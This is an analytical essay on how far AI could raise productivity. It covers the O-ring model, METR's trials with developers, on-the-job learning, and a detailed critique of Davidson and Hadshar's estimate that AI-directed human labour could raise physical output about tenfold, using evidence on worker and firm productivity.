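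### When every task has to succeed

In 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after it in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). In the model, a product is worth something only if every task succeeds, so

chance that the whole succeeds = q₁ × q₂ × ... × qₙ

where each q is the chance that one worker does one task properly. With ten workers who each succeed 90% of the time:

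- all ten at 90%: the whole succeeds 35% of the time
- one at 99% and nine at 90%: 38%
- all ten at 99%: 90%

One excellent worker makes success only 1.1 times as likely, but ten make it 2.6 times as likely. Each improvement also adds more when the other workers are already good. Raising the first worker from 90% to 99% adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of success, and raising the last adds about 8. Kremer concluded that firms with excellent staff would pay the most for another excellent worker, so the best people tend to work together.

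This makes it hard to judge a top performer's skill from results. If someone left a team of ten workers who each succeed 99% of the time to join nine who each succeed 90% of the time, their team's success rate would fall from 90% to 38%, even though their skill hadn't changed. An observer comparing the two firms might also conclude that people at the better one were 2.6 times as productive, although each was only 10% more reliable.

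The model is a reason to expect little from adding one top-level AI system to a human team, and a great deal from a workforce made up entirely of such systems. But the large gain requires the systems to be good at every task. If AI had a 99% success rate on each of nine tasks but 50% on the tenth, the whole job would succeed 46% of the time. If a person with a 90% success rate did the tenth task instead, the job would succeed 82% of the time.

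Most workplaces tolerate mistakes better than the model assumes. Ten mail sorters don't depend on one another in this way, so one who sorts twice as fast just adds more letters to the total. Where tasks do depend on one another, people notice many mistakes before they do harm. If colleagues caught and repaired half of all failures, the team of 90% workers would succeed 60% of the time and the team of 99% workers 95% of the time. The gain from replacing everyone would then fall from 2.6 times to 1.6 times.

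### Developers who already know the code

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which the people had far more job context than the AI. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools. With the tools, mostly a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, they took 19% longer. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%.

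The likely causes of the delay that METR listed included the developers' knowledge of their own code and the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about it. But the developers worked only on projects they knew, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the delay came from missing context. Some of it came from waiting for the AI and correcting its output.

The 19% figure is now out of date. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published its first results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no time saved.

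Selection probably made both savings look too small. Some developers would not join a trial that required them to do half their tasks without AI, and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than these figures showed, and decided to redesign the experiment. The models had also become better at programming in general, so the change since early 2025 doesn't show that AI had learned the projects.

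### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that missing context would remain a serious problem even for very capable models. In his view, employees become valuable mainly by building up context, studying their own failures and making small improvements as they work. A new employee may be of little use for months. A language model may do better at first, but it will keep making the same mistakes if it retains nothing between sessions.

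Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away at the first mistake, and writing notes for the next one. No student would learn to play from the notes, however good they were. He found the same problem when he used language models to help produce his podcast. He could correct a particular result, but he could not train a model over several months as he would a human editor. He expected developers to solve the problem eventually, and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person.

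Developers have since made it easier for AI systems to keep what they learn. In September 2025, Anthropic released a memory tool that lets Claude save notes in files and read them in later sessions. A system that records why a test failed doesn't have to diagnose the failure again. But the notes don't change the model's weights, so Patel's objection still applies to skills that are hard to put into words.

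Cursor, which makes a code editor, went further with one narrow skill. It reported in the same month that it was retraining the model that suggests the next piece of code several times a day, based on which suggestions users accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. This model learns from real work, but the feedback it gets is unusually quick and clear. An engineer who chooses a design may wait a year to find out whether it was good, and by then many other things will have changed.

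### Which context could a copy have on its first day?

Patel expects AI to become much more valuable very quickly once it learns on the job, because copies could merge what they learn. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why exceptional companies don't clone themselves. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. If AI systems did all the work, an owner could copy a successful firm along with its records, its habits and the partnerships within it.

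Replacing a whole team with AI systems at once would avoid several of the losses found in studies of people. A copied team would keep the experience of working together that Jaravel and colleagues found so valuable, and a new copy could read in a day what would take a human newcomer years. Filling every post at once would also produce the large gain in Kremer's model. But a firm that replaced all its staff together would lose any knowledge they had never written down, so it might do better to keep some of them until the AI systems had learned it.

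The kinds of job context differ in how easily a new copy could obtain them:

| Job context | Example | What a new copy would need |
|---|---|---|
| Records | An analyst's data on an industry | Permission to read them |
| Unwritten knowledge | Why engineers rejected an earlier design | An explanation, or time to observe the work |
| Habits shared with particular people | A surgical team that hardly needs to speak | Time working with those people |
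| Trust | A client who accepts unwelcome advice | A good record |
| Authority | Control of a research budget | A decision by the employer |
| Physical presence | Operating on a patient | A robot, or a person to carry out instructions |

Copies of an AI system might gain trust faster than people do. A new surgeon has to build a reputation over many operations, but a client who trusts one copy has some reason to trust another with the same weights. A serious mistake by one copy would also be a reason to doubt them all.

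Human colleagues may be slower to cooperate with an AI system. Groysberg and colleagues found that managers who resented a newly hired star sometimes avoided them and withheld information. They also found that the whole group's performance could suffer for years. Employees who expect an AI system to replace them would have a stronger reason to do the same, and they may be the only people who know why things work as they do.

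An employer can quickly give an AI system authority to spend money or approve a design, but only over things the employer controls. The law may still require a licensed person to sign a prescription. Physical presence is harder to grant, because an AI system that knows everything a surgeon knows still can't hold a scalpel.

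## Would the gap carry over to the production of goods?

Some of the gap would probably carry over, but much less than the best-known estimate suggests. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI systems directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Part of that increase comes from moving more people into manual work, and part seems to come from using a measure of productivity that is higher for firms with better machines. Without these two parts, and with no new equipment, the same method gives a less than threefold increase. Gains were far smaller in trials where outsiders taught better methods to people in factories.

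### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over office work before robots take over physical work. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but a manufacturer with a perfect robot design would still need years to build millions of robots. In the meantime, AI systems could direct people. They could instruct each worker, use data from workers' phones to improve a whole factory, and adjust the plans for a large project as work goes on.

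The estimate for this stage has three factors:

- more productive workers: about 2 times
- better-run organisations: about 3 times
- more manual workers: about 2 times

The product is 12, which they give as about 10. They describe the whole paper as a rough research note.

Only the first two factors are gaps between average and best performance. The third comes from adding workers, so it would be just as large if everyone were equally good at the job. Doubling the manual workforce would require as many people to move into manual work as already do it. Davidson and Hadshar think this could easily happen once AI does the office work, but they don't calculate how many people would be available.

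The two performance gaps together give a factor of 6. Later in the same paper, Davidson and Hadshar consider using this factor to estimate how much faster robots could build more robots. They call that estimate aggressive, because new factories are hard to build quickly, and settle on a factor of 2 to 4.

### From the average worker to the best

American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, but Davidson and Hadshar get their first factor mainly from two studies of output within a single firm. They consider a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best of 740 on a bell curve. They call this the 99.97th percentile, but it is the 99.87th. The first study gives the figure mentioned in the opening section, 1.6 times the mean.

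The second study, *It does not matter how hard you work* (Sheveleva, Jones and Harris, 2023), followed 540 workers who moved products from deliveries into storage at a British retailer's warehouse. An electronic system timed 2.6 million transfers, so the researchers could compare different workers handling the same product. The standard deviation of the workers' lasting productivity was 0.22 on a logarithmic scale. A worker three standard deviations above the median would therefore be exp(3 × 0.22), or 1.9, times as productive as the median worker.

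Davidson and Hadshar round these figures up to 2, partly because AI might take people beyond the standard of today's best workers. That is possible, but the warehouse data suggest a different limit, because speed depended far more on the product than on the worker. At average difficulty, a worker at the 90th percentile was 1.9 times as fast as one at the 10th, while the average worker was 4.6 times as fast with an easy product as with a difficult one. Differences between products explained over half of the variation in speed, and lasting differences between workers explained 12%.

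With an AI supervisor, someone would still have to unpack the difficult products. The supervisor could help by giving each product to the person who handles it best, and Sheveleva and colleagues found signs that some workers are better suited to some products. But if it judged people only by units per hour, it would sometimes rate a worker highly just because the delivery was easy. The retailer's managers already worried that employees, whose pay depended on output, were trying to influence which products they got.

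This argument also differs from the copying argument in a more basic way, because a copy of an AI system has all the skills of the original, while a person who receives instructions keeps their own dexterity and motivation. Sheveleva and colleagues count dexterity and effort, as well as know-how, in a worker's lasting productivity. Instructions can supply the know-how and perhaps some encouragement. If they closed half the gap between each worker and someone who produces 1.6 times the mean, average output would rise by 30%, not 60%.

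### Are the best manual workers further ahead than they look?

David Manheim objected on Twitter that the estimate's conclusion depends entirely on the bell curve. He argued that researchers usually count things like dishes prepared, which can't vary much between cooks, and that they find heavy tails when they measure outcomes such as profit or citations. He thought manual workers would differ more in consistency, quality and the ability to scale up production than in the number of items they produce.

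Benjamin Todd replied that the studies he had seen usually found normally distributed output, even when researchers tried to measure it objectively. He agreed that the studies might understate the differences by missing things such as a worker's effect on team morale. When someone asked for evidence of heavy tails among manual workers, Manheim said he had none, but that he wouldn't expect such differences to show up in the figures people collect.

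Replacing the bell curve with a lognormal one makes little difference by itself. If the standard deviation is 20% of the mean, a worker three standard deviations above the mean on a bell curve produces 1.6 times the mean, and a worker at the same percentile on a lognormal curve produces about 1.8 times. Manheim's objection therefore matters only if the usual counts of output miss most of what makes a worker valuable. That may be true in some trades, such as welding. Two welders may finish the same number of joints in a day, but if one welder's joints fail ten times as often, they will cost more to repair years later. When a product has many parts that must all work, as in the O-ring model, even small differences in reliability compound.

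Davidson and Hadshar mention a much wider spread in a footnote about robots, citing a study by O'Boyle and Aguinis for the claim that workers one, two and three standard deviations up produce 2, 7 and 25 times as much as the median. But that study covered researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A 25-fold gap in award nominations is not evidence that the best bricklayer is 25 times as productive as the median one.

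### From the average firm to the best-run

For the second factor, Davidson and Hadshar move firms up by two standard deviations, to a level that about 2% of firms exceed. They use three for workers but only two for firms because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but could improve its equipment much less without advanced robots. Three papers on firms' productivity give them a range of 1.7 to 3.7 times, and they choose 3.

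The range is so wide mainly because economists measure productivity in two ways. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, so it may double when a furniture factory buys automatic saws. Total factor productivity rises by much less, or not at all, because the saws count as an input.

One of the three papers reports both measures. According to Cunningham, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Productivity Dispersion, Entry, and Growth in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, a factory at the 75th percentile of its industry has 2.4 times the labour productivity of one at the 25th, but only 1.7 times the total factor productivity. If productivity is lognormal, these ratios give the level two standard deviations up:

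1. The 25th and 75th percentiles are 1.35 standard deviations apart.
2. For labour productivity, σ = ln(2.4) ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.65, and exp(2 × 0.65) ≈ 3.7 times the median.
3. For total factor productivity, σ = ln(1.7) ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.39, and exp(2 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 times the median.

The labour productivity figure matches the top of Davidson and Hadshar's range. But it includes the advantage of better machines, which is the part they say AI couldn't quickly supply, so total factor productivity is the better measure here. A more recent paper from the same research programme, Blackwood, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Job Tasks, Worker Skills, and Productivity*, puts the total factor productivity of the 90th-percentile factory at 2.9 times that of the 10th. An older American estimate was 1.92 times. The same calculation for each gives:

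| Measure, US factories in the same industry | Reported ratio | Two standard deviations up ÷ median | Two standard deviations up ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity, older estimate | 1.92 (90th ÷ 10th percentile) | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Total factor productivity, Cunningham and colleagues | 1.7 (75th ÷ 25th) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Total factor productivity, Blackwood and colleagues | 2.9 (90th ÷ 10th) | 2.3 | 2.1 |
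| Labour productivity, Cunningham and colleagues | 2.4 (75th ÷ 25th) | 3.7 | 3.0 |

A factor of about 2 therefore has better support than a factor of 3.

Using even a factor of 2 assumes that other factories could learn whatever makes the top ones more productive, but some of the gap has other causes. Blackwood and colleagues measure output by revenue, adjusted for price changes, so a factory whose brand lets it charge more than its rivals looks more productive, even if it makes the same number of shoes from the same leather. Teaching its methods to other shoemakers would not produce more shoes. The measured gap also depends on the treatment of faulty data. The US Census Bureau corrects factories' survey answers, and in one comparison the spread of productivity was half as large in the corrected data as in the original answers.

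Factories in the same industry may also do different work. In 2017, 22% of American computer-making establishments with at least 100 staff employed no production workers. Blackwood and colleagues suggest that some of them may have automated production, while others may design and market products that contractors make. An AI adviser that helped an assembly plant assemble computers better wouldn't thereby turn it into a successful design office.

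Luck affects firms as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether productivity gaps between factories widen when firms experiment. In high-tech industries, after the rate of new factory openings rose by one percentage point, the gap grew 2.9 percentage points a year faster for two years. Productivity growth slowed at first. Over the following two years, the gap's growth slowed sharply. This fits a pattern in which many firms try new methods, the successful ones expand and others close. If so, some of the best firms took a gamble that succeeded, and an adviser could not have known beforehand which gamble to recommend. Once the results are known, though, AI might spread the successful method much faster than competition does.

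### Does the estimate count good workers twice?

Some firms may be more productive because they employ better workers. In that case, multiplying the gap between workers by the gap between firms would count part of the advantage twice. In a review that Blackwood and colleagues cite, the economist Chad Syverson lists managers' ability and the quality of inputs among the possible reasons for differences between firms.

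Blackwood and colleagues linked about 333,000 factory-years of records to data on staff occupations. They first adjusted each factory's working hours for the skill of its workforce, using the average national wage for each occupation. This barely changed the productivity gap, which should have shrunk if skilled staff explained it in a simple way.

They then allowed the relationship to differ between industries and between levels of skill, and looked at tasks and occupations in more detail. This more detailed model accounted for 16% of the variance in total factor productivity, or 22% when larger factories had more weight. In high-tech industries, the weighted figure was 35%. None of these figures establishes cause and effect, because a productive factory may hire more engineers because it is successful.

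If 22% of the variance in their data comes from better workers, removing this double counting would lower the firm factor only from 2.1 to 1.9 times the mean. But their method treats everyone in an occupation as equally skilled, so it can't distinguish a factory with excellent welders from one with poor welders. Davidson and Hadshar count those differences in skill in their first factor, so the true amount of double counting could be larger.

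### More labour with the same machines

Multiplying the three factors also assumes that better or more numerous workers raise output in full proportion. With a fixed number of machines, they usually won't. Twice as many sewing-machine operators can't make twice as many shirts if they have to share the machines. A common way to allow for this is

output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where A is total factor productivity, K is equipment and L is labour. The exponents are only illustrative. Doubling both equipment and labour doubles output, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

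Davidson and Hadshar's estimate assumes twice as many workers, each twice as productive, which amounts to four times as much labour. With fixed equipment, this multiplies output by 4^0.6, or about 2.3. Better-run organisations multiply that by 3, so output rises to about 7 times its original level instead of 12. The table shows how the result falls further as the other assumptions change.

| Assumptions, with equipment fixed | Calculation | Rise in output |
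|---|---|---|
| The three original factors | 3 × (2 × 2)^0.6 | 6.9 times |
| Firm factor of 2, from total factor productivity | 2 × (2 × 2)^0.6 | 4.6 times |
| Worker factor of 1.6 as well | 2 × (1.6 × 2)^0.6 | 4.0 times |
| No extra manual workers either | 2 × 1.6^0.6 | 2.7 times |

The last row is the gain from closing the two performance gaps alone, if AI could bring every worker and firm up to these levels.

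This limit would be temporary. If firms could add equipment as fast as output grew, the original three factors would eventually raise output about 25-fold, a larger increase than Davidson and Hadshar claim. Better organisation would also make the new equipment more productive, and some of the extra output would go into still more equipment. But they note that a new factory normally takes one to two years to build, so re-equipping a whole economy would take much longer, and by then robots might be doing much of the work.

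One commenter on the estimate pointed out that metal and chemical plants typically run day and night already. Better instructions to their staff would add little, because the furnace or reactor limits how fast they can produce. Factories that make finished goods may have more room to increase output. The commenter used an AI model's estimate that they run about 100 of the 168 hours in a week. Running all 168 hours would then raise their output by about two thirds, provided they could get enough materials.

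The commenter concluded that AI direction alone could not produce ten times as much of the same goods. But a tenfold rise in the value of output might be possible if manufacturers switched from products like cars to products like robots, which use much less material for their price. Repair and maintenance also offered more room for improvement, since a mechanic who finds faults sooner can fix more machines without another factory.

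### Larger gaps between countries

Another commenter asked why the estimate compares workers only within one industry and country. The commenter suggested that a company could open a factory in India, hire people with little training and use cheap AI direction to raise them to a much higher standard. One of the two authors agreed that the estimate suits the United States better and might be too low for other countries, but added that factors other than workers' ability may limit output there.

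Factories differ more in productivity in poorer countries. Across industries in China and India, the 90th-percentile factory has on average more than five times the total factor productivity of the 10th. The older American ratio was less than two. This larger gap may give AI more room to raise productivity, but some of it exists because capital and labour are in the wrong places. A badly run factory with political connections may get cheap loans, while a better one can't borrow enough to expand.

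Economists have estimated that total factor productivity in manufacturing would rise by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India if the two countries distributed capital and labour among their factories as efficiently as the United States does. These gains are large for an economy but much smaller than the fivefold gap between factories, and they would come from moving resources to the better factories rather than improving the others. An AI system might help a bank find the better factories, but the bank would still have to be willing to lend to them.

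### Teaching factories better methods

Bloom and colleagues (2013) ran a randomised trial to test whether ordinary factories could adopt the practices of well-run ones. They paid for management consultants to work with large textile firms near Mumbai. The consultants spent several months helping some plants introduce standard practices, such as recording quality defects, maintaining machines regularly and tracking yarn stocks. Other plants received only a short assessment.

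Productivity rose by 17% in the first year at the plants that got the full help, and within three years their owners were opening more plants. The owners hadn't adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some had never heard of the practices, and others doubted that they would be profitable. An AI adviser could provide this information cheaply.

But 17% is far from a doubling. If the productivity of Indian factories is lognormal and the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th is 5, one standard deviation is about 0.63 on the logarithmic scale. A 17% rise moves a factory up by a quarter of a standard deviation, while Davidson and Hadshar assume a move of two standard deviations. The comparison is a little unfair, because the consultants taught a limited set of practices and then left. About nine years after the trial, researchers found that the plants had dropped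 around half of the practices they had adopted. Managers had moved on, and directors lacked the time to keep the practices going. An AI manager would not leave or run short of time, so it might keep these gains and add to them each year.

A better method can also fail because it hurts the people who have to use it. Atkin and colleagues (2017) studied football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, where workers use metal dies to cut pentagons and hexagons from sheets of artificial leather. The researchers designed a die that cut more pentagons from each sheet and gave it to a randomly chosen group of firms. More than a year later, few of those firms were using it.

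The new die saved the owner's material but slowed the cutters down while they learned to use it. Most firms paid cutters by the piece, so the cutters lost money and had a reason to tell the owner that the die didn't work well. In a second experiment, the researchers offered a cutter and a printer at some of the firms about a month's earnings if they showed that they had mastered the new method. This small payment raised adoption significantly.

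AI-directed human labour would face the same problem if the instructions made work harder or threatened workers' pay. A system that monitored the cutting through a camera worn by the workers could show the owner how much leather the new die saved. Workers would then find it harder to mislead anyone about the savings, but they might refuse to wear the camera. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that raising productivity this way might reduce workers' freedom, and that human adaptability and regulation would affect how fast firms could do it.

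### Does AI advice help weaker workers most?

If AI brings average workers closer to the best, its advice should help weak workers much more than strong ones. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found this pattern among about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. An AI system monitored each conversation and suggested replies. It was trained on past conversations, so its suggestions could pass on the methods of the most successful agents. The company introduced the system gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet.

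Agents with the system resolved 14% more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled hardly improved. So AI narrowed the gap, but the average gain was far below the 50–85% that would come from raising everyone to the level of the top 1%, judging by Hunter and colleagues' figures for simple and medium-complexity jobs.

Other office experiments have found similar patterns. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants 18 business tasks, such as generating ideas and writing persuasively. With GPT-4, a 2023 AI model, consultants who had scored in the lower half beforehand improved the quality of their work by 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%. The gap between the two groups shrank from 22% to 4%. Choi and Schwarcz found that GPT-4 helped law students near the bottom of the class match those at the top, who did slightly worse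 with it than without it.

These results may not transfer to physical work. A consultant can copy a paragraph from GPT-4, and a support agent can send a suggested reply unchanged, so the AI does part of the job. A plasterer who hears perfect instructions still has to spread the plaster, and the quality of the finish depends on how steady the plasterer's hand is.

Kanazawa and colleagues (2022) studied a case closer to AI-directed human labour, a system in Japan that suggested routes on which taxi drivers were likely to find passengers. It reduced the time less skilled drivers spent looking for passengers but didn't help skilled drivers, narrowing the productivity gap between the two groups by about 14%. Most of the gap remained, even though choosing where to drive is a part of the job that depends almost entirely on information. Some of the gain may have come at other drivers' expense, since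 two taxis can't pick up the same passenger.

Advice doesn't always narrow the gap. In a randomised trial in Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp. They found no clear effect on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial improved their results by about 15%, while the weaker ones did about 8% worse. The owners had to decide which questions to ask and which suggestions to follow, and good judgment about both may be part of why some had been more successful to begin with. The AI-directed labour that Davidson and Hadshar describe would leave fewer of these decisions to the worker, because the system would observe the work and give specific instructions. Current AI systems are also much more capable than GPT-4. But a workshop owner would still have to decide whether to buy a machine the AI recommends,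 and find the money for it.
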